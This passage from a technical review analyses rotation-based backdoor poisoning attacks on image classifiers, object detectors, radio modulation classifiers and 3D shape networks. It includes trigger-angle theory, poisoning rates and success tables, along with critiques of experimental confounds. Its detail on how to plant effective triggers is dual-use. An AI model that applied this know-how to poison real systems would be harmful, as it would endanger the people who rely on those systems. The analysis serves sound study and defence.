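Wu and colleagues conclude from their model (Theorem 1) that, with enough training data, the best classifier is most vulnerable when the test image is upside down, even if the attacker used a 15° trigger in training.

This follows because the log-odds form a straight line with positive slope, $\beta/\sigma^2$, so the odds of the target label keep growing up to the largest possible angle. The tail of a bell curve falls so steeply that a small difference in distance from the centre produces a huge ratio between the heights of the two curves. With $\beta = 15°$ and $\sigma = 5°$, both curves are practically zero at 60°, but the poisoned curve is about 50 trillion times as high as the clean one. Under the model, an image at 60° is therefore almost certainly poisoned, although images of either kind would almost never appear there.

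Wu and colleagues tested their poisoned road-sign networks at every fifth degree and found that the network with a 15° trigger was most vulnerable at about 20° rather than at 15°. The model explains why the peak lies past the trigger angle. At a rate of 1%, turning the test images by 20° instead of 15° raises predicted success from 49% to 83%, because most of them then clear the boundary at 15.2°.

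Wu and colleagues attribute the fact that success does not keep rising to the lack of data in the tails. With the same numbers, the 400 or so poisoned training images would include about 63 above 20°, nine above 25° and on average fewer than one above 30°. The clean images would include about one above 20°. The network therefore has almost no training images beyond 30°, so its training does not determine what it does there.

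They tested this explanation by giving each original training image an extra random rotation, which put more images at large angles. When they increased the spread of these rotations, the most vulnerable test angle rose, as they had expected.

Theorem 1 also depends on the shape of the tails. If natural tilts had exponential tails, which fall more slowly, the odds would rise up to the trigger angle and then stay level. With even heavier tails, such as the Cauchy distribution's, the odds would peak slightly past the trigger angle and then decline, even with unlimited data. Natural tilts could well have heavy tails, since a few signs are bent or photographed at odd angles. The peak near 20° may therefore reflect the true distribution of angles as well as the shortage of data.

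### Low variance and sufficient strength

Wu and colleagues also apply two general conditions for an effective trigger. The trigger should change a feature that varies little in clean data, and the change should be large enough. Both conditions come from *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), which studies attackers who start with a trained clean model and adjust its weights.

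Zhang and colleagues asked how far the weights have to move. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples, which shows how strongly those examples pull on the weights and in which direction. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which shows how quickly clean performance suffers when the weights move in each direction. If the backdoor requires the loss on poisoned examples to fall by $\Delta$, a weight change $\delta$ that achieves this exists with a size of at most approximately

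$$\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{\Delta}{\lVert g\rVert\,\cos\!\big(g,\,H^{-1}g\big)}$$

A strong trigger makes $\lVert g\rVert$ large, so a smaller change is enough. The cosine is largest when $g$ and $H^{-1}g$ point the same way, and clean performance suffers least when the clean loss is also flattest in that direction. In logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the flattest directions correspond to the features that vary least in clean data. Zhang and colleagues give the blank corner of an image as an example. They argue for this link only in logistic regression, so it is only a heuristic for deep networks.

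To check the second condition, Wu and colleagues measured a clean network's loss on rotated images, as a sign of how much rotation changes what the network detects. On GTSRB, trigger angles that raised this loss above 0.1 worked well. The attack's success rate also rose abruptly with the angle, in one setting from zero with a 30° trigger to almost 100% with a 50° trigger. As evidence for the first condition, they found that rotation augmentation, which makes angles vary more in training, weakens the backdoor at small trigger angles.

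The angle model combines the two conditions into one ratio. Predicted success exceeds 50% when the boundary $x^*$ lies below the trigger angle, which happens when

$$\frac{\beta}{\sigma} > \sqrt{2\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

The table gives the smallest trigger angle that meets this condition for three amounts of natural tilt.

| Poisoning rate | Required ratio $\beta/\sigma$ | Tilt of 1° | Tilt of 5° | Tilt of 10° |
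|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.6 | 2.6° | 13.2° | 26.4° |
| 1% | 3.0 | 3.0° | 15.2° | 30.3° |
| 0.3% | 3.4 | 3.4° | 17.0° | 34.1° |
| 0.01% | 4.3 | 4.3° | 21.5° | 42.9° |

The natural spread of poses matters far more than the poisoning rate, because a turn of a few degrees stands out only if the objects share nearly the same pose.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for triggers that shift every input by the same vector. When the clean data follow bell curves, the best direction for the shift is the one in which the data vary least. Any shift works, however small, along a direction in which the clean data do not vary at all. This result holds as the amount of training data grows without limit, at a fixed poisoning rate, so it does not guarantee that a tiny shift will work on a real dataset.

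A rotation does not shift the pixels of every image by the same vector. But Wang and colleagues allow the inputs to be features that a network has computed, so their result could apply if a rotation changed the features of every image in much the same way. A network that estimates angles, like those Woehrer trained, computes at least one number that changes this way.

### The price of fewer examples

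In the angle model, cutting the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the required trigger angle by a factor of only 1.4. Models that have to learn the trigger from data pay more. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated the cost for two simple classifiers, again with a fixed vector as the trigger. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger needed for a given success rate, then for small $\rho$

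$$\alpha \propto \rho^{-1/2} \;\;\text{(linear classifier)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \rho^{-1/4} \;\;\text{(with a learned feature)}$$

With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong. The second classifier adds the square of one feature, chosen to match the trigger, and needs a trigger only about three times as strong. Both classifiers lose almost no clean accuracy, because the loss shrinks with the square of the poisoning rate. In experiments on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, networks that learned their own features also needed weaker triggers than networks with frozen features, so the ability to learn features makes a backdoor easier to install.

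Training with a stronger trigger can make a backdoor attack less successful. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger at test time fixed and varied only its strength in training. In both their theory and experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image network, the attack's success rose to a peak and then fell as the training trigger got stronger, while clean accuracy kept improving. They explain that examples with a very strong trigger are so easy to separate from the rest that they have little influence on the weights.

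The angle model shows a similar peak, because the boundary moves outwards when the trigger angle is large. Suppose the attacker can tilt a real sign by only 20°, the natural spread is 5° and the poisoning rate is 1%. Predicted success is 83% if the training images were turned by 15°, 59% for 30° and 16% for 45°.

### When a small rotation can work

The network has to detect the turn, and any error in its estimate of the angle adds to the natural spread. If the errors followed a bell curve and averaged 3.76°, as in Woehrer's large experiment, $\sigma$ would be about 4.7° even for perfectly upright objects, and a backdoor with a 1% poisoning rate would need a trigger of about 14°. With the 0.81° average from the smaller collection, about 3° would be enough.

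These figures are rough, because they come from networks trained to estimate angles, and a backdoored classifier may do so less accurately. They suggest that a trigger of a few degrees is unlikely to work on ordinary photographs. The 5° turns that Li and colleagues tried on 3D shapes are more plausible triggers, because point clouds store exact coordinates and often share a pose.

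## Poisoning experiments on images

Two groups independently published rotation backdoors for images in 2022. Both trained networks on GTSRB road signs, but Wu and colleagues found a 15° trigger much weaker than larger rotations, while Xu and colleagues reported almost perfect success at 16°. Much of the difference probably comes from how each group prepared its images.

### One kind of sign or many

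Wu and colleagues used a small convolutional network that labelled 97.68% of test signs correctly after training on clean data. Their target label was the 20 km/h speed limit sign. The attacker added poisoned images drawn from a separate pool of 1,213 photographs to the training set and left the clean images unchanged.

The table shows the success rates for four trigger angles, first for attacks on stop signs alone and then for attacks on many kinds of signs.

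| Poisoned images | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stop signs (0.01%) | 15% | 62% | 69% | 65% |
| 10 stop signs (0.025%) | 57% | 73% | 79% | 86% |
| 20 stop signs (0.05%) | 66% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| 120 signs of many kinds (0.3%) | 32% | 60% | 62% | 65% |
| 400 signs of many kinds (1%) | 58% | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| 1,200 signs of many kinds (3%) | 72% | 88% | 89% | 88% |

The biggest gain comes between 15° and 30°. Beyond 30°, a larger angle helps much less than more poisoned images do.

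Poisoning a single class takes far fewer images. Four stop signs rotated by 45° gave a higher attack success rate than 120 signs of many kinds rotated by the same angle. Those 120 images were spread over 43 classes, an average of fewer than three per class.

A stop sign is a regular octagon, so its outline looks the same after a turn of 45° or 90°. At those angles the network had to rely on the lettering or the background to detect the rotation. The background turned with the sign because Wu and colleagues rotated the whole scene.

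The attack reduced clean accuracy only slightly. The network with four poisoned stop signs at 45° scored 97.58%, about 13 more errors than the clean network on 12,630 test images. Every network with a trigger of 30° or more stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the clean one, and only the 15° trigger caused a larger drop.

However, overall accuracy is a weak check on an attack against one class. Stop signs are a small part of the test set, so a network could misread many upright stop signs and still score well.

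### Faces

The face-recognition experiments used photographs of 100 people from the YouTube Faces collection, with 100 training photographs of each. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks, VGGFace and FaceNet. Before the attack, both networks recognised every clean test photograph.

When the attacker targeted one person, a single poisoned photograph rotated by 15° gave 50% success with VGGFace and 40% with FaceNet. Five photographs raised VGGFace to 100% but left FaceNet at 40%. Each person had ten test photographs, so each one accounts for ten percentage points. At 30°, five poisoned photographs were enough for 100% success with both networks.

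At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker adds about ten photographs, which can show at most ten of the 100 people. With a 45° trigger, the backdoor still worked on 95% of rotated test photographs with VGGFace and 97% with FaceNet. The networks had therefore learned to respond to rotation even in people who never appeared in a poisoned photograph.

With the same ten poisoned photographs, the 15° trigger worked only 1% and 5% of the time. Even with 100, it worked only 56% and 42% of the time. Clean accuracy stayed at or above 99.7% throughout.

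### Attacks on object detectors

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while an object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box. An attacker can therefore have two goals against a detector. In a misclassification attack, the detector finds the rotated object but gives it the target label, and in a hiding attack, it does not report the object.

Wu and colleagues tested both attacks on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with labelled objects in 20 classes, with the YOLOR detector. To make a poisoned image, they cut a bottle out of another photograph, rotated it and pasted it into a VOC scene. For the misclassification attack, they drew a box around the bottle and labelled it "person". For the hiding attack, they added no box, so the bottle counted as background during training. An attacker who can change only the images, not the labels, could therefore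 still attempt a hiding attack.

Rotation alone causes a detector to miss objects, so the success rate of a hiding attack is hard to interpret without a baseline. The clean detector found 85.7% of pasted upright bottles but missed 49.1% of those turned by 30° and 79.7% of those turned by 90°. The table compares this baseline with detectors trained at a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Trigger angle | Missed by the clean detector | Missed after the hiding attack | Called "person" after the misclassification attack |
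|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 36.4% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| 30° | 49.1% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| 45° | 59.3% | 92.1% | 99.2% |
| 90° | 79.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The hiding attack succeeded most often at 90°, but it added only 15 percentage points to the misses that would have happened without it, compared with 48 at 15°. Wu and colleagues give no baseline for the misclassification attack. A clean detector presumably rarely mistakes a rotated bottle for a person, so most of that attack's success probably comes from the backdoor.

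The 15° trigger worked much better on bottles than on road signs. One likely reason is that the bottle turned while the scene around it stayed upright. Wu and colleagues suggest that a detector can use the angle between the object and the rest of the image, a cue that disappears when the whole image turns. The test used only 30 different bottles, so it covered less variety than the road-sign test.

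These experiments also measured the damage to upright objects of the attacked class. After the 15° attacks, the detector's detection rate for upright bottles fell from 85.7% to 69.0% for misclassification and 67.6% for hiding. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the rate fell below 60% for both attacks. With triggers of 30° or more, it stayed within three percentage points of the clean detector's rate.

Average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, did not reveal this damage. Measured over the ordinary VOC test images and all 20 classes, it was 89.0% for the clean detector and slightly higher for every poisoned one. A user who checked only this score would have accepted a detector that missed about a third of the pasted upright bottles.

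The test on upright bottles also controls for pasting. A cut-out bottle can have unnatural edges, which the detector might have learned to respond to. If the edges alone had activated the backdoor, pasted upright bottles would have activated it too, but they mostly did not when the trigger angle was 30° or more. At 15°, the edges or the small difference in angle may have contributed to the errors.

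The poisoning rate is uncertain because the paper gives it as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another for the same results. With about 16,000 training images, the lower figure would mean one or two poisoned images.

### A trigger with correctly labelled neighbours

In their BATT attack, Xu and colleagues rotated the poisoned images 16° anticlockwise. They rotated the other training images, which kept their correct labels, by random angles of up to 10° in either direction.

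Without these correctly labelled neighbours, most training images would be either nearly upright or turned by 16°, and the network could switch to the target label almost anywhere in between without increasing its loss much. With the neighbours present, a network that switched below 10° would misclassify many training images, so it has to switch between 10° and 16°. In the angle model from the theory section, with a natural spread of 1° and a poisoning rate of 5%, the neighbours move the boundary from about 8° to about 13°.

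The neighbours constrain only the inner side of the boundary. The training set contains almost no correctly labelled images rotated beyond 16°, so training does little to prevent larger angles from activating the backdoor.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, BATT rotates and relabels 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and slightly rotates the other 47,500, which are the neighbours. Xu and colleagues count only the relabelled images in the poisoning rate, so their attack requires far more access at 5% than Wu and colleagues' does at the same rate. *IBD-PSC* (2024), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, lists BATT in one place among attacks that only poison data and in another among attacks that control the training.

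Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with all images resized to 32 by 32 pixels. They also tested a shift of six pixels to the right as a trigger, alongside correctly labelled images shifted by up to three pixels. For comparison, they trained networks with an ordinary patch trigger.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: success | GTSRB: clean accuracy | GTSRB: success |
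|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.26% | 9.98% | 97.51% | 5.75% |
| Patch | 91.95% | 97.24% | 97.39% | 94.79% |
| 16° rotation | 90.35% | 99.70% | 97.32% | 99.97% |
| Six-pixel shift | 91.74% | 99.66% | 96.77% | 99.92% |

Rotation and the shift both had higher attack success rates than the patch. Rotation lowered clean accuracy by almost two percentage points on CIFAR-10, while the shift lowered it by less than one on either dataset. The choice of target label made little difference to attack success, as the rotation backdoor still worked at least 99.9% of the time with two other target labels on GTSRB.

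The method failed at very small trigger angles, where both attack success and clean accuracy fell. Xu and colleagues explain that images rotated this slightly behave like mislabelled outliers. An image turned by 3° looks like thousands of correctly labelled images, so training gives the network little basis for classifying it differently.

### Success at other test angles

A backdoor trained at one angle usually works at others too. Wu and colleagues tested their many-class road-sign networks across all angles to find the vulnerable range, where at least half of the rotated signs received the target label. This range was 25° to 45° with a 30° trigger and 75° to 110° with a 90° trigger.

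Both ranges extend further beyond the trigger angle than below it, as the angle model would lead one to expect.

Wu and colleagues think the wide range makes the attack more practical, because nobody can set the angle of a real object exactly. It also makes accidental activation more likely. A sign that had slipped by 35° on its own would fall inside the vulnerable range of the 30° backdoor.

Xu and colleagues regard it as a flaw that angles near the trigger angle also activate the backdoor. In their tests on GTSRB, attack success dropped sharply at angles away from 16°, as they intended, but some nearby angles still worked fairly often. The six-pixel shift behaved the same way. They leave the problem for future work.

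Xu and colleagues do not report a version of BATT without the correctly labelled neighbours, so their results do not show how much the neighbours contributed to this sharp drop. The empty corners of a rotated image could also produce a sharp drop, because their size changes with the angle.

### Black corners

The empty corners that digital rotation leaves grow with the angle at first. For a rotation by $\theta$ between 0° and 90° inside a frame of the same size, they take up this share of the frame:

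$$1-\tan\!\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)-\tan\!\left(45^\circ-\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

Rotating an image by 16° leaves empty corners that cover 10.6% of the frame, or about 108 pixels in a 32×32 image. At 10°, the largest angle among BATT's neighbours, they cover 7.3%, or about 75 pixels. Much smaller marks can serve as triggers. *IBD-PSC* reports 100% success on CIFAR-10 with a nine-pixel patch and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. If the corners are black, a network could therefore learn to respond to them and ignore the object's tilt.

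Wu and colleagues cropped the corners away, but the rotated images still had a slight blur that the clean training images lacked. Two results suggest that blur was not the main cue. The 15° trigger was much weaker than the 45° trigger, although software has to blend pixels at both angles. The 90° trigger worked well, although rotating an image by 90° need not blur it. The 90° results are therefore the cleanest evidence that orientation alone can be a trigger.

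Xu and colleagues do not say how they filled the corners or mention any cropping. On CIFAR-10 they could not have cropped from a wider view, because the dataset's images are only 32 pixels wide. BATT's corners were probably black, since that is the usual default.

The correctly labelled neighbours only partly control for this. They also have empty corners and blur, so a network cannot infer the target label just from the presence of either. But the empty corners are larger at 16° than at any angle up to 10°, and a network could learn the difference in size.

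BATT's high success rates suggest that the network detects the empty corners. In the angle model, success that high requires the objects' natural tilt and the network's error in measuring it to have a combined spread of only about 1°. The tilt of frogs, birds and aeroplanes in photographs varies by much more than that. The shape of the empty corners depends only on the rotation that the software applied, so natural tilt would not affect it.

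*IBD-PSC* reports a result that strengthens the suspicion. The paper describes training on GTSRB with random rotations of up to 15° in either direction, yet BATT's 16° trigger still succeeded 99.8% of the time at a 10% poisoning rate. If those rotations applied to every training image, correctly labelled signs with a total tilt near 16° would have outnumbered poisoned ones by about four to one. A network that responded only to the sign's tilt should then usually have given the correct label.

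The shift trigger has the same problem. Moving an image six pixels to the right leaves an empty strip that covers 192 of its 1,024 pixels, while the neighbours' strips cover at most 96. The position of objects in CIFAR-10 varies by more than a pixel or two, so the strip is a more reliable sign of the shift than the object's position. Xu and colleagues do not say how they filled the strip either.

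However, Xu and colleagues also activated their GTSRB backdoor with camera photographs of tilted signs, which have no artificial corners. This suggests that the road-sign network had learned something about the tilt of the sign itself. They report no comparable test for CIFAR-10, where an explanation based on image content is least plausible.

### Why the results at 15° and 16° differ

The two studies are most comparable on GTSRB. Wu and colleagues got 72% success with a 15° trigger and 3% of images poisoned, while Xu and colleagues got 99.97% with a 16° trigger and 5% poisoned. One extra degree and a slightly higher poisoning rate cannot easily explain the gap.

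*IBD-PSC* also reports results for BATT at low poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached 96.1% success with 0.5% of images poisoned and 99.3% with 1%, so it does not need a high poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues' 15° trigger reached only 58% at 1%, but that was on road signs, so the two results are not directly comparable.

The neighbours are also a poor explanation. They make the backdoor more selective, but they put correctly labelled images closer to the trigger angle, which would lower the success rate for an ideal classifier that judges only the object's tilt. A real network might still benefit, because the neighbours could teach it to measure angles more precisely, but neither study tested this.

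The networks also differ, which can matter. In the face experiments, five poisoned photographs at 15° gave 100% success with one pretrained network and 40% with the other. Still, the most likely explanation is that BATT's images kept their empty corners and Wu and colleagues' images did not. Running BATT on road signs cropped from wider views would test this directly.

The results of Wu and colleagues are therefore the better guide for a real tilted object. They suggest that a 15° trigger can work on road signs but is much less reliable than one of 30° or more.

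### Later repetitions

Few researchers have repeated these experiments on newer networks. The broadest repetition from 2025 or 2026 is in *REFINE* (2025), a paper about a defence that alters inputs before they reach the network. The paper includes BATT among seven attacks, with the default settings and a 10% poisoning rate.

| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 92.48% | 100% |
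| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 88.40% | 99.99% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 86.45% | 100% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 68.66% | 99.99% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 50 classes | 67.76% | 100% |

The vision transformer is the only one of these networks that is not convolutional. It cuts the image into small squares and learns how they relate to one another. Its clean accuracy was low, but it was similarly low under the other six attacks, at 66% to 67%, so the rotation was not the cause. The network mislabelled almost a third of ordinary images but still recognised the trigger nearly every time. The trigger was therefore much easier to learn than the objects, as one would expect if it included conspicuous black corners.

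The effect on clean accuracy is less consistent. In *IBD-PSC*, a network with a BATT backdoor scored 69.5% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, while networks with six other kinds of backdoor scored between 76.8% and 82.3%. In *REFINE*, on 50 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy with BATT was within the range for the other attacks.

These repetitions are not fully independent of the original, because both papers ran BATT with BackdoorBox, a software toolbox whose lead author, Yiming Li, also co-wrote BATT. The repetitions confirm that the attack works across several architectures, but they probably handle the corners of the rotated images the same way the original did.

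Other recent work mostly omits rotation triggers. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that most tests use convolutional networks and simple, visible triggers, and that vision transformers remain largely unexplored. Abbasi and colleagues' examples of triggers that transform the input include reflections, warping and image resizing, but not rotation. *DETOUR* (2026), which concerns attacks on object detectors, treats rotation as an obstacle because a patch seen from a different angle looks different and may fail to activate the backdoor.

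No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a newer architecture to repeat Wu and colleagues' experiments with cropped images and several trigger angles. The evidence for rotation triggers in digital images without black corners therefore still comes mainly from the networks they tested in 2022.

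## Poisoning experiments on radio signals and 3D shapes

Rotating a radio signal or a point cloud leaves no empty corners or blur, so experiments on these data avoid the main doubt about rotation triggers in images. But the main radio experiment lacks a baseline, and the 3D experiments mostly use shapes that share a pose.

### Radio signals

A digital transmitter sends bits by switching a wave among a fixed set of amplitude and phase combinations. The modulation type determines the set. Each combination is a point in the plane of in-phase and quadrature components. In 8PSK, eight points are evenly spaced around a circle, so only the phase changes. In QAM16, sixteen points form a four-by-four square grid, so both amplitude and phase change.

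A modulation classifier identifies the modulation type of a short stretch of received signal. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu suggest that a receiver could use one for authentication by accepting only signals of one type. An attacker who could get another type classified as the permitted one would pass this check.

They attacked such a classifier in 2019, two years before Li and colleagues tried rotation on 3D shapes. They used a public dataset with 11 modulation types at 20 noise levels, and 1,000 examples of each type at each level. The main experiment used only two types, QAM16 and 8PSK. They rotated some QAM16 examples in phase, relabelled them as 8PSK and trained a convolutional network on the resulting data. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

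With 100 poisoned examples, the network labelled more than 90% of rotated QAM16 signals as 8PSK at every noise level. Even with 400, its accuracy on unrotated signals stayed very close to that of a clean network. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu describe the 100 examples as 10% of all samples, which would be right if they were counting only the 1,000 QAM16 examples at one noise level. If they trained on one noise level at a time, the training set held about 1,600 examples of the two signal types, and the poisoning rate was about 6% by the definition used for the image experiments.

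They do not state which angles they used. They write that they considered a wide range and that a small rotation is enough, but they give no success rate for any particular angle. The QAM16 grid limits the choice because it looks the same after a quarter turn. Turning it by 50° has the same effect as turning it by 40° the other way, so it can never be more than 45° from its usual orientation.

The success rate at the noisiest levels is hard to interpret, because a network could label almost every rotated signal as 8PSK without detecting the rotation. At the worst level, −20 decibels, the noise has 100 times the power of the signal, and a network can barely tell the two types apart. It then does best by always giving the more common label, which is 8PSK after the poisoning. Its clean accuracy would be about 50%, the same as an unpoisoned network would get by guessing. This explanation fails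 at low noise, where always answering 8PSK would greatly reduce clean accuracy.

The experiment also needs a baseline for rotation alone. Because there are only two labels, any rotated QAM16 signal that the network misclassifies counts as a successful attack. None of the three accuracy measures that Davaslioglu and Sagduyu define shows how often a clean network labels a rotated QAM16 signal as 8PSK. But they found that success rose with the number of poisoned examples, which suggests that rotation alone does not explain the attack's success.

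A phase trigger would also be harder to use over the air, because the phase of a received wave depends on the distance it has travelled. At 2.4 gigahertz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so moving an antenna by 3.5 millimetres changes the phase by 10°. Receivers commonly estimate and correct the phase before they read the data, which could also remove the trigger. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu say that the attacker does not need to know how the channel alters the signal, but they tested the attack on an existing dataset, not on new transmissions.

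### Turning aligned shapes

The evidence from 3D shapes is more detailed. In PointBA, Li and colleagues rotated shapes by 10° about the vertical axis and relabelled them, at a poisoning rate of 5%. They used ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart, which has 16 classes, and reduced each shape to 1,024 points. They trained PointNet and three later networks that make more use of how neighbouring points are arranged. The table shows the attack success rates.

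| Network | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 95.5% | 93.2% | 99.6% |
| PointNet++ | 95.2% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| DGCNN | 94.8% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| PointCNN | 95.8% | 93.1% | 100% |

The attack barely reduced accuracy on clean inputs. Compared with the clean networks' scores in *Appendix of “PointBA”* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the largest drop was 1.2 percentage points, for DGCNN on ShapeNetPart. In six of the twelve cases, the poisoned network scored slightly higher than the clean one.

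The choice of target label made little difference to the attack's success rate. When Li and colleagues used each of ModelNet10's ten classes as the target with PointNet++, the rate ranged from 95.8% to 98.8%. It stayed above 90% at most of the poisoning rates they tried and fell slightly below that at poisoning rates of 3% or less.

Turning the shapes by 10° about either of the other two axes gave success rates between 97.4% and 99.6% with PointNet++. These rates are three to four percentage points higher than for the vertical axis on every dataset. The gap may be chance, because Li and colleagues report rates of 95.2%, 98.8% and 92.8% in three experiments that appear to use the same setting (PointNet++ on ModelNet10, with a 10° trigger and "table" as the target).

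### How small the angle can be

Li and colleagues also varied the trigger angle and concluded that about 5° is enough. Their figures support this, and even 2.5° worked most of the time. The last column of the table gives the predictions of the angle model from the theory section, with a poisoning rate of 5% and a natural spread of 0.66°. The spread was chosen here to fit the data.

| Trigger angle | Measured success | Predicted success |
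|---|---|---|
| 1.25° | 27.9% | 27% |
| 2.5° | 86.9% | 87% |
| 5° | 92.1% | over 99% |
| 10° | 92.8% | over 99% |
| 20° | 93.6% | over 99% |
| 40° | 93.2% | over 99% |

Clean accuracy was between 92.1% and 93.1% at every angle, so the smallest triggers did no visible damage either.

A single value for the spread reproduces both results below 5°, which gives the model some support, though only from two points. From 5° upwards, measured success levels off well below the model's prediction. The same mismatch appeared at large angles on road signs, which suggests that something other than confusion between turned and unturned shapes limits success.

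The fitted spread is the important number, and it is less than a seventh of the 5° spread used in the worked example for road signs. A 2.5° trigger with 5% of samples poisoned succeeded more often on point clouds than a 15° trigger with 3% of images poisoned did on road signs, where the success rate was 72%.

The likely reason is that the shapes are aligned in a common pose. Many are computer models with flat sides, and in an aligned desk, for example, all the points on one side can share a coordinate exactly. After a 2.5° rotation, the two ends of that side differ in that coordinate by 4.4% of the side's length. A point-cloud network receives the coordinates directly, so it can detect a difference that would be lost in the pixels of a small photograph.

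This is an example of the low-variance condition from the theory section, because training on aligned data does not teach the network to ignore a small change in orientation.

By the same reasoning, a small trigger angle should fail on scans of streets and rooms, where objects face in all directions. If headings varied by 10° instead of 0.66°, then under the angle model, 50% success at the same poisoning rate would require a trigger of about 24°. If objects faced every direction equally often, no heading would be unusual, and a turn about the vertical axis could not serve as a trigger. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) produced this variation artificially with rotation augmentation, and the attack's success rate collapsed once the random turns extended well past the trigger angle.

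Most real objects stand upright whichever way they face, so a tilt off the vertical would probably be unusual in many scenes where a 10° turn would not. Li and colleagues give the example of a car tilted slightly upwards, which the network labels as a plant. Their results for the other two axes suggest that a tilt works at least as well as a turn on benchmark data.

### Near-rotations on meshes

The two common ways to store a 3D shape are point clouds and meshes. A mesh is a surface made of flat faces, usually triangles, that meet along their edges. Many neural networks that process meshes accept only closed surfaces, so an attacker cannot place a loose ball of points beside the object. Moving the corners of existing faces, however, keeps the surface intact. Fan, He and colleagues (2022) used this in *Be Careful with Rotation* to design NRBdoor, a trigger that works on both meshes and point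 clouds.

Their starting point is that programs often estimate rotations from imperfect sensor data. The matrix that such a program produces can contain small errors, so it is close to a rotation without being one exactly. NRBdoor imitates these errors. It multiplies the coordinates of every point by

$$R_n = I + N$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and $N$ is a small matrix that stays the same for all poisoned shapes.

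Unlike with a true rotation, $R_n^{T}R_n$ generally differs from $I$, so the trigger changes distances. Suppose, as an illustration, that $N$ has a single non-zero entry of 0.4:

$$R_n = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_n^{T}R_n = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1.16 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is a shear, which turns a square into a slanted parallelogram. This is equivalent to stretching the shape by 22% in one direction, squeezing it by 18% in the perpendicular direction and rotating it by 11.3°. Entries on the diagonal of $N$ would instead stretch or shrink the shape along an axis. NRBdoor is therefore not a rigid transformation, and a network can detect it from the distortion, the rotation or both.

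To choose $N$, Fan and colleagues compared random candidates by how well a network learned each one in a short trial run. They assume the attacker can change only the training data, but the trial runs use the same type of network as the victim's, so the attacker would have to know or guess that type.

They measured the trigger's strength by summing the entries of $N$. The table lists this sum as the noise level, along with the results on three mesh collections at a 5% poisoning rate.

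| Dataset | Network | Noise level | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | MeshCNN | 0.4 | 92.16% | 92.56% | 100% |
| Cubes | SubdivNet | 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cubes | MeshWalker | 0.4 | 98.60% | 98.48% | 100% |
| Manifold40 | MeshNet | 0.9 | 88.40% | 91.00% | 100% |
| Manifold40 | SubdivNet | 0.8 | 91.22% | 91.02% | 99.13% |
| Manifold40 | MeshWalker | 0.9 | 90.5% | 89.79% | 97.22% |
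| Shrec16 | MeshCNN | 2.2 | 98.60% | 97.50% | 98.82% |
| Shrec16 | MeshNet | 1.2 | 90% | 86.67% | 96.72% |
| Shrec16 | DiffusionNet | 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 86.66% |

Shrec16 was the hardest dataset to attack and required much stronger distortion. It has only 480 training meshes, so a poisoning rate of 5% means 24 poisoned meshes. Fan and colleagues suggest that this was too few for the network to learn a subtle trigger, and concede that a noise level of 2.2 is no longer stealthy. On Cubes, which has 3,722 training meshes, the attack on MeshCNN reached 100% success at a poisoning rate of 2%.

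NRBdoor succeeded more than 93% of the time on ModelNet40 point clouds with PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. Rotation alone had worked about as often with these networks in PointBA, so the distortion brought no clear benefit there.

### Why pure rotation failed on MeshCNN

Fan and colleagues also tried ten random pure rotations as triggers, using MeshCNN on Cubes. The attack success rate averaged 8.26% and never exceeded 12.88%. They conclude that a pure rotation cannot plant a backdoor in a mesh network, and that the attack requires adding noise to the rotation matrix.

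The design of MeshCNN suggests a narrower conclusion. For each edge, the network receives the angle between the two faces that meet there, angles inside those faces and ratios of lengths, but not the coordinates of the corners. None of these numbers changes when the whole mesh turns, so the network cannot distinguish a turned mesh from an unturned one. In Manoj and Blum's terms, its capacity for memorising rotations is zero, and the poisoned meshes are just mislabelled examples.

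The lowest success rate among the ten rotations, 4.55%, fits this explanation. Cubes has 22 classes, so one would expect a rate of about 4.5% (1 in 22) if the network gave the target label only to meshes that truly belonged to the target class.

The 100% success of NRBdoor on MeshCNN must then come from the distortion, which changes angles and length ratios. This result is evidence about shearing and scaling, not about rotation as a trigger. Fan and colleagues did not test pure rotations on the other mesh networks. A network that uses the coordinates or the directions of the faces could well learn a rotation trigger, as point-cloud networks do.

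### Rotation as an aid to another trigger

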